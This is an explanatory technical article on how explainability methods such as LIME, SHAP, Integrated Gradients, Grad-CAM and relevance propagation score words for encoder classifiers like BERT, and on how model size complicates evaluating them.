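# Evaluating explainability methods for encoder language models of different sizes

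## What is an encoder language model, and what counts as explaining one?

An encoder language model is a neural network that processes a whole text at once and turns it into vectors, lists of numbers that other software can use to classify the text or search for similar ones. It does not generate text. The best-known example is BERT, which Google researchers introduced in 2018. A BERT classifier might give a film review a 95% probability of being positive, but that output does not show which words influenced the prediction.

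Explainability methods try to score how much each word contributed to the model's output. Encoders range from a few million parameters (the numbers set during training) to more than a billion, and a method that works well on a small one may work better, worse or just differently on a large one. This is hard to test, partly because "large" has several meanings and partly because an explanation can look good without being accurate.

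### From a film review to a probability

Before an encoder language model processes a review such as "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb," a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, the units the model works with. Common words are usually one token each, while rarer words are split into pieces. The tokenizer in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) has a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens and puts a special classification token in front of every text.

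The model then converts each token to a vector. It stores a table with one row per vocabulary entry, and the row for "superb" is that word's embedding, or starting vector. BERT adds a second embedding for the token's position and a third that marks which text the token belongs to when the input is a pair of texts. In BERT-base, the smaller of the two original models, every vector has 768 numbers. At this stage, apart from the effect of position, "thin" has the same vector here as it would in a laptop review.

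Self-attention adds context to each token's vector. In each layer, the model computes a set of weights for every token over all the tokens in the text, and uses those weights to mix information from their vectors. BERT-base does this 12 times in parallel within a layer, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. The vector for "thin" can now carry information from "plot", and the vector for "superb" information from "but". BERT-base has 12 such layers. After the last one, every vector can depend on the whole sentence, including the classification token's vector, which started with no content from the review.

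The last step uses only that vector. Call it h, and let W be a matrix with one row of weights per class and b a list with one constant per class. The classification layer computes

z = Wh + b, and then p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The second formula, the softmax, turns raw class scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If the review gets a score of 2 for positive and −1 for negative, the probabilities are about 0.95 and 0.05.

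The weights come from two rounds of training. In pre-training, Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens at random, masked most of them, and trained the model to predict the originals from the words on both sides. In fine-tuning, a developer adds the classification layer and trains the whole network on labelled examples. A few thousand are typically enough, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). For a two-class task on BERT-base, the new matrix adds 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights to the existing 110 million, and fine-tuning adjusts all of them. Devlin and colleagues note that the classification token's vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning. So explaining a sentiment prediction means explaining the fine-tuned classifier, and two teams that fine-tune the same BERT on different reviews have two models to explain.

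### Encoders and text generators

Chatbots run on decoders, which generate text one token at a time. In a decoder, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. The decoder's vector for "thin" therefore can't include information from the later word "superb", but the encoder's can. Apart from this difference, BERT-base and the first GPT model had nearly identical architectures.

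For years it was hard to tell how much this difference matters, because researchers compared encoders and decoders that also differed in size, data and training. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) largely solved this problem in *Seq vs Seq* by training pairs of models, one encoder and one decoder, on the same data with the same recipe. The encoders did better at classification and retrieval, and the decoders did better at generation. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, an encoder with 400 million parameters beat a decoder with a billion, even though the decoder had extra training as an encoder.

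Encoders attract less attention than chatbots but do a great deal of routine work. Hugging Face (2025), a site where developers share models, counted downloads from its 50 most-downloaded publishers and found that text encoders made up more than 45% and decoders 9.5%. Downloads are a crude measure of use, since automated systems can fetch the same file repeatedly and the count excludes the biggest generators, which run behind private services. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* still reports a similar pattern in a 2026 snapshot, where only one of the ten most-downloaded models had a text-generation tag.

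Search is one of the main uses of encoder models. Google has a ranking model called RankEmbed BERT, and in September 2025 a US judge ordered the company to share data behind it with competitors (PPC Land, *Google's RankEmbed system forced to share secrets in antitrust remedy*). Encoders are also used for sentiment analysis. *Large-Scale Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Reasoning-Infused LLMs* (2026) applies the recipe above, nearly unchanged, to ModernBERT-large, a newer encoder with 395 million parameters, because generators with billions of parameters are too expensive where efficiency matters. Moderation systems use the same kind of classifier to flag abusive posts. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, released in April 2026, is a close relative that screens text for private information, labeling names, addresses and passwords in a single pass.

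Privacy Filter began as a decoder, a model that generates text. OpenAI replaced its output layer with a classifier and retrained it to use context in both directions. *NeoMME* (2026) lists several other such conversions, so a 2026 encoder may well have started as a decoder.

### What "larger" can mean

Model size normally means the number of parameters. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models*, Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita (2025) compared explainability methods on five encoders and used parameter count as a measure of each model's "complexity". The counts ranged from 14.5 million for TinyBERT to a stated 1.5 billion for a DeBERTa model. But parameter count combines several properties that could affect an explanation in quite different ways: depth (the number of layers), width (the length of each token's vector) and vocabulary size, which sets the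 number of rows in the embedding table.

Depth and width often grow together, as they do from BERT-base (12 layers, width 768) to BERT-large (24 layers, width 1024), but width can also grow without depth. The two largest encoders that Weller and colleagues trained both have 28 layers. The larger has a billion parameters rather than 400 million because its vectors have 1792 numbers instead of 1024.

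Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, give a handy approximation for the size of an encoder:

parameters ≈ 4LH² + 2LHF + VH

where L is the number of layers, H the width, F the inner width of the feed-forward networks and V the vocabulary size. The first term covers self-attention, the second the feed-forward networks, and the third the embedding table.

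Comparing XLM-R large with BERT-large shows why the breakdown matters. XLM-R large handles 100 languages and has 550 million parameters, while BERT-large has 335 million. Both models have 24 layers, a width of 1024 and an inner width of 4096, so the formula's first two terms are the same for both, about 302 million parameters in total. The models differ in vocabulary size. XLM-R has about 250,000 tokens and BERT-large about 30,000, which at 1024 numbers per token makes 256 million parameters against 31 million. That difference of 225 million accounts for the entire 215 million gap between the models, and the excess comes from rounding and from what the formula leaves out.

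An English review of 13 tokens uses at most 13 rows of that table. Hugging Face's *Bekko Embedding* points out that multilingual encoders in general only look up rows in the table when they run. XLM-R large therefore has 64% more parameters than BERT-large, but its layers do the same amount of work on each token. The two models also differ in training data and in how they split words, and either difference could change an explanation. Mersha and colleagues place the two models next to each other in their order of model sizes, but any difference between the two models' explanations does not come from extra depth or width.

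ALBERT has far fewer parameters than BERT without a similar cut in computation. In *ALBERT*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019) stored the weights of one layer and reused them in every layer. They also shrank the embedding table by giving each token a vector of 128 numbers and expanding it to full width afterwards. ALBERT-large has the same depth and width as BERT-large, but 18 million parameters instead of 334 million. Most of the difference follows from the formula. One layer at that width has about 12.6 million weights, and BERT-large stores 24 different sets of them, while ALBERT-large stores one set and runs it 24 times.

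ALBERT reuses the same weights across its layers, which saves storage, but it still runs every layer. An 18-fold cut in parameters made training only about 1.7 times faster. The widest version, ALBERT-xxlarge, has about 30% fewer parameters than BERT-large but trains about three times slower. Its 12 layers would hold about 2.4 billion parameters if each had its own weights.

| Model | Layers | Width | Vocabulary | Sets of layer weights | Parameters |
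|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 24 | 1024 | 30,000 | 24 | 334 million |
| XLM-R large | 24 | 1024 | 250,000 | 24 | 550 million |
| ALBERT-large | 24 | 1024 | 30,000 | 1 | 18 million |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 12 | 4096 | 30,000 | 1 | 235 million |

(Even the count for one model is a little loose. BERT-large has 340 million parameters in Devlin and colleagues' paper, 335 million in Conneau and colleagues' and 334 million in Lan and colleagues'.)

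For some newer designs, the total parameter count can overstate how much of the network processes each token. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, for example, has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million of them for each token.

### What counts as an explanation

The explanations considered here are post-hoc, meaning they explain a trained model without changing it. They are also local, meaning each one covers a single prediction, such as the 95% for this review, rather than the model's general behaviour. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys many forms of explanation for language models. The most important form for encoder classifiers is the attribution method, which scores each word or token by its contribution to the prediction. Some attribution methods alter the input and measure how the output changes, while others use quantities from inside the network.

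For the film review, a method might give "superb" +0.6, "acting" +0.1 and "thin" −0.3, where a positive score means the word pushed the model towards "positive". Software usually shows such scores as a heat map over the text. There is no set of correct scores to check them against, although they look authoritative.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which earlier work had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and researchers often measure it by how closely the top-scored words match the ones that human annotators mark as reasons. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states explicitly that an explanation can be convincing regardless of whether the model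 was right or the explanation is faithful.

Suppose reviews that mention acting were nearly always positive in the training data, and the classifier learned this pattern. It labels the review positive because of "acting" and makes almost no use of "superb". A method that highlights "superb" gives an explanation that is highly plausible, since most readers would choose the same word, but unfaithful. A method that highlights "acting" would seem less plausible to those readers, but it would expose a real fault in the classifier.

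If larger encoders rely more on the words that people would choose, plausibility will increase with model size even when the attribution method is no more accurate.

Asking users does not solve the problem. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with its help because the nicer-looking heat maps go with correct answers, even though every score is random. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, since anyone who understood the model well enough to grade the explanation would not need one. In their worst case, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model made the prediction.

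They also doubt that any method will ever be strictly faithful, since an explanation simplifies the model and must lose something. They propose asking *how* faithful a method is, and suggest that the answer may differ between models and tasks. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether faithfulness also varies with model size.

### Why size might matter

One reason is that models combine words, while a list of importance scores gives each word a single number, as if the words contributed independently. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption and decline to endorse it. Neither word in "not bad" is positive by itself, but the phrase is, and in the film review "but" shifts the balance between the two halves of the sentence. A larger model can combine words in more complex ways, and the more it does so, the more a list of separate scores leaves out. However, even a very large encoder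 could still rely almost entirely on "superb" in an easy sentiment task.

The other reason is depth. Some attribution methods work backwards from the prediction, redistributing its score from each layer to the one below until they reach the input. The redistribution rules are approximate, and BERT-large has twice as many layers as BERT-base, so errors have more chances to build up. This concern does not apply directly to methods that only change the input and record the output. Depth also does not always increase with parameter count. XLM-R large has 215 million more parameters than BERT-large, and ALBERT-large has only 18 million in total, but all three have the same number of layers.

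## How do methods that alter the input score words?

Leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP test whether a classifier used a word by removing it, running the classifier again and measuring how the output changes. They don't need access to the network's internals, so the same code can explain an encoder of any size or design. They differ in which altered copies of the text they make and in how they turn the classifier's outputs into scores.

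A two-word text is enough to show the differences. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives the following probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| Words present | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0.4 |
| "bad" | 0.1 |
| "not bad" | 0.8 |

Each word alone lowers the probability, but together they raise it from 0.5 to 0.8. There is no obvious way to divide that rise between them.

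### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out makes one altered copy per word, with only that word missing. If f is the classifier's output, the score of word i is

f(full text) − f(text without word i).

For the input "not bad", the model outputs 0.8. Removing "not" lowers the output to 0.1, so "not" scores 0.7, the size of the drop. Removing "bad" lowers the output to 0.4, so "bad" scores 0.4.

Each score correctly measures how the output would change if that one word were missing. But the scores add up to 1.1, although the two words together raised the output by only 0.3, because each score includes the whole joint effect of the pair. Redundant words can instead get scores that are too low. If a review calls a film both "superb" and "excellent", removing either one may change nothing, and both words then score close to zero even though the classifier relies on them.

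### LIME

LIME removes many words at a time. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) is based on the idea that a simple linear model can imitate a classifier on texts similar to the one being explained, even though the classifier may be too complicated to describe as a whole. The coefficients of this linear model, called the surrogate, are the word scores.

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what the standard software does with a text of d distinct words:

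1. It picks a random number from 1 to d and deletes that many distinct words, chosen at random, wherever they occur. By default it makes 5,000 copies like this.
2. It runs the classifier on each copy i and records the probability y_i of the class.
3. It gives each copy a weight π_i that depends on the share t of distinct words removed: π_i = exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / 2ν²). The bandwidth ν controls how quickly the weight falls, and its default is 0.25. A copy with half its words missing gets a weight of about 0.5, and one with 90% missing gets about 0.02.
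4. It finds the coefficients β that minimise

Σ_i π_i (y_i − β_0 − Σ_j β_j z_ij)² + λ‖β‖²,

where z_ij is 1 if copy i contains word j and 0 if not. The last term discourages large coefficients, but with 5,000 copies and a short text it makes little difference.

For "not bad", we can leave out the last term and include each of the four texts once in the fit, with equal weight. The score for "not" is then the average output with the word minus the average output without it: (0.4 + 0.8)/2 − (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3. The same calculation for "bad" gives 0.45 − 0.45 = 0.

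LIME's default weights change this result. They give the full text a weight of 1, each single word about 0.5, and the empty text 0.0003. The empty text hardly counts, so the surrogate can use its three coefficients (one per word and the constant β_0) to fit the other three texts almost exactly. The scores are then 0.7 and 0.4, the same as leave-one-out. With a bandwidth of 0.5, they are 0.54 and 0.24.

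The classifier and the text are the same in every case. Only the bandwidth has changed, and "bad" has gone from having no influence to having a lot. Mardaoui and Garreau saw something similar in one of their experiments, where the score for the word "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the setting. (In a real run, the scores also depend on how often the random draw produces each copy.)

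### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it. For a text classifier, the players are words and the payoff is the change in the output. Imagine adding the words to an empty text one at a time. A word's contribution is the change in output when it arrives, which depends on the words already there, so the Shapley value averages that contribution over every possible order of arrival. For n words, with v(S) as the output when only the words in the set S are present, the formula is

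φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain word i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S arrive before word i.

The words in "not bad" can be added in two orders. If "not" is added first, it changes the output from 0.5 to 0.4, a contribution of −0.1. If it is added second, it changes the output from 0.1 to 0.8, or +0.7. The average is 0.3. For "bad", the contributions are −0.4 and +0.4, which average to 0. The two scores sum to 0.3, which equals the change in output from the empty text to the full text.

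SHAP applies Shapley values to machine-learning models. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that among methods that give each feature one additive score, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores sum to the change in output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score cannot fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every context.

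These are good properties, but they don't make the scores easy to interpret. The score for "bad" is zero because two large effects cancel out, and a word that had no effect on the classifier's output would also score zero.

Exact Shapley values also need an output for every subset of the words. That means 512 texts for a nine-word review and more than 10^60 for a 200-word one. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, estimates the values from a sample of subsets. Like LIME, it fits a weighted linear surrogate, but a copy that keeps k of the n words gets the weight

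(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. The weight is infinite for the empty text and the full text, so in practice KernelSHAP forces the surrogate to match the classifier exactly on both.

In the example, this fixes the sum of the two scores at 0.3. On their own, the single-word texts would give scores of −0.1 for "not" and −0.4 for "bad", which sum to −0.5. That is 0.8 below the required total, and since the two texts have equal weight, the fit adds 0.4 to each score. The result is again 0.3 for "not" and 0 for "bad".

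| Method | "not" | "bad" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| Linear fit, LIME weights, bandwidth 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| Linear fit, LIME weights, bandwidth 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Linear fit, equal weights | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Shapley values, or KernelSHAP with every copy | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

The last two rows match because the text has only two words. With three or more words, an equally weighted fit and the Shapley values usually differ.

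*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats KernelSHAP as one of a family of local approximations, which differ in the altered inputs they use and how they weight them. LIME's weights fall steadily as more words are removed, while KernelSHAP's are high when either very few or nearly all words are removed. In a nine-word text, KernelSHAP gives a copy with one word missing and a copy with only one word left each 35 times the weight of a copy with four words left.

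### What the copies cost

Every altered copy of the input needs a full pass through the model. Leave-one-out needs one pass per word plus one for the original, while LIME needs 5,000 by default. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, but one from a large image network took about ten minutes.

The computation these methods need grows with the size of the encoder, though total parameter count predicts it poorly for models such as XLM-R and ALBERT. BERT-base has about 85 million weights in its layers and BERT-large about 302 million, so each altered copy of the input takes roughly 3.6 times as much computation on BERT-large as on BERT-base.

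Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) timed KernelSHAP on BERT-base, using an A100 data-centre GPU, in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*. One restaurant review took 3.5 seconds with 200 altered copies and 123 seconds with 8,000. If time grows in proportion to computation, 8,000 copies on BERT-large would take more than seven minutes per review, or about five days for a thousand.

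It would be a mistake for researchers with a fixed budget to use fewer copies for the larger model. Fewer copies make the scores noisier, so the larger model would seem harder to explain for a reason unrelated to how it works.

### Different scores on every run

LIME and KernelSHAP choose their altered copies of the text at random, so two runs on the same text and model can give different scores. To measure this variation, Yang and colleagues ran KernelSHAP with five random seeds on fine-tuned BERT-base models, using 500 Yelp reviews and 500 sentence pairs from MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. They compared the word rankings from different runs using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

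| Copies per text | Rank correlation, Yelp | Shared words in top five, Yelp | Rank correlation, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 0.24 |
| 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.45 | 0.52 |
| 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.73 | 0.76 |

With 200 copies, two runs typically agreed on only one of the five most important words in a Yelp review. Rankings became less stable as texts got longer, and this was already clear at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues think this happens because single words and short phrases can have a large effect on the label, and a small sample of copies from a long text misses many of them.

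The differences were easy to overlook in the raw scores. With 25 copies, the mean squared difference between runs rounded to zero, even though the rankings were almost unrelated.

A slower estimator did better. It adds words to the text in random orders, as in the definition of the Shapley value. With 25 orders per review, it reached a correlation of 0.84 but took 184 seconds per review.

Adding copies reduces KernelSHAP's sampling error slowly. *Shapley Values* (2025) proved that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so halving it takes four times as many. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) measured KernelSHAP's error on text classifiers that were not encoders but were simple enough for exact Shapley values to be computed. With 1,000 copies, the largest error in a typical text was between 10% and 43% of that text's highest score, depending on the dataset. The experiment left out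 long film reviews because they would have needed far more copies.

Researchers still use much smaller samples. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) ran SHAP on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT with 100 evaluations per text. Some of its texts were short sentences, which should be less affected by this than Yelp reviews, but with so few evaluations, some of the difference between the three models could easily be noise. Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, also saw noticeable variation between KernelSHAP runs on short sentences with DistilBERT, but did not measure it.

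*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on tabular data such as loan applications, two SHAP runs on the same model and applicant could give completely different top-three features, even when the model was confident. Part of that variation comes from the random rows of data that SHAP uses to replace the values it removes. Text explainers that always replace removed words with the same token avoid this source of variation, but they still choose at random which words to remove.

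Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because distant copies get little weight. However, instability between runs has since become the most frequent criticism of the method, according to *Green LIME* (2025). Fixing the random seed makes a run repeatable but no more accurate. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's scores stabilize with enough copies, but the number their proof requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words. This is a worst-case bound, and real texts probably need far fewer copies, but the proof doesn't show that a practical number is enough for long texts.

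Sampling noise can also distort tests of other properties, such as stability. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) discusses an earlier experiment in which LIME's explanations changed after small edits to the texts. That experiment may have underestimated LIME's stability, because LIME's scores vary between runs even when the text stays the same.

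### When words interact

More copies cannot fix a surrogate that has the wrong form. In the "not bad" example, the equally weighted fit predicts 0.6 whenever "not" is present and 0.3 whenever it is absent, so it is wrong by 0.2 on all four texts. The usual measure of fit is

R² = 1 − Σ(f − f̂)² / Σ(f − f̄)²,

where f is the classifier's output for a copy, f̂ the surrogate's prediction and f̄ the average output. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Here it is 0.36.

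Ribeiro and colleagues suggested reporting the fit along with the explanation. The fit could also help test whether larger encoders combine words in more complex ways. If they do, R² should fall as the encoder grows, provided the texts and the altered copies stay the same.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) measured how well explanations fit the outputs of DistilBERT, a small encoder, on film reviews of different lengths. LIME's average R² was 0.83 for reviews of 8 to 15 words, 0.67 for 32 to 63 words and 0.59 for more than 1,000. Adding a score for every pair of words raised R² to 0.96 for the 8-to-15-word reviews and 0.90 for the 32-to-63-word reviews, so most of what LIME missed in these two groups came from pairs. In one of the paper's examples, "Her acting never fails to impress", masking "never" turns the prediction negative. Methods with one score per word give positive scores to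 both "never" and "fails", which makes little sense to a reader who sees the words separately.

Sampling noise does not fully explain the poor fit on long reviews. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found in *ProxySPEX* that a linear surrogate for DistilBERT stopped improving as they added copies, while a surrogate that included interactions kept getting better. But finding interactions takes many copies. SPEX needs between 16,000 and 43,000 per text at its main setting, and ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many for explanations of similar quality.

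KernelSHAP scores poorly on this measure, with an R² of 0.62 on the shortest reviews and below zero on reviews of 32 words or more. The test is unfair to KernelSHAP because Shapley values divide up the output for the full text and are not meant to predict the output for altered copies.

None of these results isolates the effect of model size, because they compare reviews of different lengths rather than models of different sizes. Kang and colleagues got lower LIME fits (0.29 to 0.53) for a text generator with three billion parameters, but on question answering rather than sentiment. *LAMP* (2025) reports an R² of 0.17 to 0.42 for linear surrogates of GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial text generator, but those surrogates did not use individual words as features. Larger models may well rely more on interactions, but in these comparisons the task, the features or both changed along with the model.

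A low R² is good evidence that the scores leave something out, but a high R² is weak evidence that they are right. With LIME's default weights, the surrogate for "not bad" has a weighted R² above 0.99 because it has three coefficients and only three texts to match, yet it misses the interaction between the two words entirely. On tabular data, *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that LIME's R² stayed almost constant while its scores changed.

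### Texts unlike the training data

On average, LIME deletes about half of the distinct words in each copy of the text. Without "thin", "but", "acting" and "superb", the film review from earlier becomes "The plot is, the is". BERT's pre-training masked only a small share of each text, and fine-tuning normally uses complete texts. The classifier still returns a probability for the fragment, but its training did not constrain what that probability should be.

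"Removing" a word can mean different things. The standard LIME software deletes it. Kang and colleagues replaced it with the token for unknown words, and Yang and colleagues replaced it with the padding token, which normally fills the unused space after a short text. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that this choice is part of what the scores mean, because different definitions of absence lead to different Shapley values.

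Lundberg and Lee's definition replaces missing words with ones that are likely given the words that remain. This is hard to compute, so in practice they treat features as independent of one another, although the words in a sentence are not.

An adversary can exploit the difference between real and altered texts to mislead these methods. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* cites earlier work in which an adversary hid a model's bias from both LIME and SHAP by exploiting the model's behaviour on unnatural inputs.

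Differences between altered inputs and real text can also distort comparisons of model sizes. Two encoders might treat every real review alike but respond differently to altered text such as "The plot is, the is", perhaps because one had more pre-training. LIME and SHAP would then score words differently for the two encoders. Faithfulness tests that delete words have the same problem.

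## How do methods that read the model's internals score words?

While an encoder processes a review, it computes attention weights and a new vector for every token in every layer. Some attribution methods calculate scores from these numbers, or from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each number. Most of these methods need between one and a few dozen passes through the model, whereas KernelSHAP may need thousands. But these methods depend on the model's design, so a formula that suits one architecture can fail on another.

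### Gradient times input

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input number changes slightly. Nobody can change a word slightly, so these methods work on the word's embedding instead. If x_i is the embedding of token i and f is the output for one class, the token's score is

x_i · ∂f/∂x_i.

The dot means multiplying each number in the embedding by its gradient and adding up the products.

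The "not bad" example works here too if words can be partly present. Multiply the embedding of "not" by a and the embedding of "bad" by b, where 0 removes the word and 1 leaves it unchanged. The simplest smooth function that gives the same four probabilities as before (0.5 with neither word, 0.4 with "not", 0.1 with "bad" and 0.8 with both) is

f(a, b) = 0.5 − 0.1a − 0.4b + 0.8ab.

With both words fully present, the gradient is −0.1 + 0.8 = 0.7 for "not" and −0.4 + 0.8 = 0.4 for "bad". These scores match leave-one-out because the function is linear in each word when the other is held fixed, so the slope stays the same as a word goes from fully present to absent.

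Real encoders are nonlinear, so the slope at the actual input can be misleading. In the film review with a 95% probability of being positive, the raw class scores were 2 and −1. If "superb" supplies that whole gap of 3, the probability would be 0.5 without it, so the word's true effect is 0.45. But gradient times input gives "superb" only 0.14, because the probability curve is almost flat near 0.95. Explaining the gap between the raw class scores avoids this particular problem, since that gap has no ceiling, but functions inside the network can flatten out in the same way.

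Gradient methods also differ in how they turn a gradient vector into one number. The formula above keeps the sign, so a word can count for or against a class. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, instead used the length of the gradient vector when they tested gradient methods. A length is never negative, so it can't show whether a word like "superb" or "thin" counts for or against a class. They cite an earlier comparison in which no way of reducing the vector was consistently best.

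### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients deals with the flat part of the curve by averaging gradients along a path. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) defines the score as

IG_i = (x_i − x'_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x' + α(x − x')) / ∂x_i dα,

where x' is a baseline input that stands for "no information". For text, the paper suggests embeddings made entirely of zeros. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real text.

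In the film review, the path includes the steep part of the curve, so "superb" gets its full 0.45. In "not bad", both words fade in together, so a and b both equal α. The gradient for "not" is −0.1 + 0.8α, which averages 0.3, and the gradient for "bad" is −0.4 + 0.8α, which averages 0. These averages match the earlier Shapley values because the example function is simple. On a real encoder, the two methods usually differ.

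The scores add up to f(x) − f(x'), here 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. This property, called completeness, helps researchers check the error introduced when software replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. With ten steps and the gradient taken at the end of each, "superb" gets 0.42 instead of 0.45. (With a single step and a zero baseline, the method reduces to gradient times input.) A larger encoder will need more steps for the same accuracy if its output curves more sharply along the path. Researchers who compare encoders should therefore check how far the total score is from f(x) − f(x') for each model, instead of using the same number of steps for all of them.

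Different paths can divide the total differently and still satisfy completeness. If the path brings in "not" first and then "bad", "not" scores −0.1 and "bad" scores 0.4, which also sum to 0.3. In the opposite order, "not" scores 0.7 and "bad" scores −0.4. The 2017 paper argued that the straight line is the only path that satisfies its axioms, but others later found counterexamples, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) recount in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. They give sets of axioms that only the straight line satisfies. One set combines completeness with three other conditions, including that a feature with no effect on the function's output must score zero.

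The baseline matters more in practice. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends one with an output near zero, but a two-class sentiment model may return any probability for a row of zero vectors. Suppose two encoders both give a review a probability of 0.95, but their baseline outputs are 0.5 and 0.9. The first encoder's scores must sum to 0.45 and the second's to 0.05, even if both process the review identically. Score sizes are therefore a poor basis for comparing encoders, although word rankings may still be comparable. The intermediate embeddings along the path also match no real token, so this method also has a form of the unnatural-text problem.

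Kancharla found Integrated Gradients the most stable of three methods on DistilBERT, and it highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging". Kancharla judged this by looking at bar charts of the scores, so the finding is mainly evidence of plausibility.

### Grad-CAM on text

Grad-CAM comes from image recognition. A convolutional image network produces feature maps, grids of numbers that show where in the picture a pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each map A^k by its average gradient and adds them up:

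α_k = average over positions of ∂f/∂A^k, and then score at position i = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k_i).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the result contains only evidence for the class.

In a text encoder, the row of token positions can replace the image grid, and the 768 dimensions of BERT-base's token vectors can serve as the feature maps. *Better Reasoning Behind Classification Predictions with BERT for Fake News Detection* (2022) made this substitution for CAM, the simpler method that Grad-CAM extends, and changed the classifier to average all the token vectors before the last step.

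That change makes sense because a standard BERT classifier uses only the classification token's final vector, so the gradient for every other final vector is exactly zero. If we apply the original Grad-CAM formula to these final vectors, its averaging step causes the classification token's gradients to be multiplied by the other tokens' vectors. "Superb" can then get a high score even though its final vector has no effect on the output.

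*Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers* (Hou and Castanon, 2023) drops the averaging and computes ReLU(Σ_k h_ik × ∂f/∂h_ik) for the output h of any chosen layer. Applied to the embeddings, this is gradient times input with the negative scores removed. Deeper in the network, the vector at the position of "thin" also holds information from the rest of the review, so its score reflects more than the word "thin". To handle this, Hou and Castanon use the part of BERT that predicts masked words in pre-training. For each position, this part gives a probability to every word in the vocabulary, and they use the probabilities of the words in the text to divide the position's score among those words. BERT learns to make these predictions only from the final layer, but they conjecture that the method also works on earlier layers.

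These choices affect any comparison of model sizes. "The last layer" comes after 12 rounds of mixing in BERT-base and 24 in BERT-large, so the same instruction produces two rather different explanations. Papers often leave such details out. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, audited 175 papers that used Grad-CAM or similar methods on image transformers, and most of them did not fully explain how they had adapted it. Wall and colleagues list six places within a single transformer layer where the calculation could start. (*Contrast-CAT* (2025), a later method for text, uses several layers at once and compares each token's vector with one from a reference text.)

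### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, or LRP, starts with the output score and hands it back through the network one layer at a time. The amount that reaches a number inside the network is its relevance. For an ordinary linear layer, the usual LRP-epsilon rule is

R_i = Σ_j [ x_i w_ij / (Σ_k x_k w_kj + ε × sign) ] × R_j,

where x_i w_ij is what input i contributed to unit j, and "sign" is the sign of the sum next to it. Each input receives a share in proportion to its contribution. If one input contributed 3 to a unit and another contributed −1, the unit's value is 2. If its relevance is 4, the inputs receive 6 and −2.

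The total is still 4, so the rule conserves relevance. The small constant ε matters when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 3 and −2.99, the shares without ε would be 300 and −299 times the unit's relevance. Including ε limits the size of these shares but loses a little relevance.

Passing relevance back through a transformer with ordinary gradients does not conserve the total relevance. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) rewrote gradient times input as a redistribution rule and found two components that do not conserve the total.

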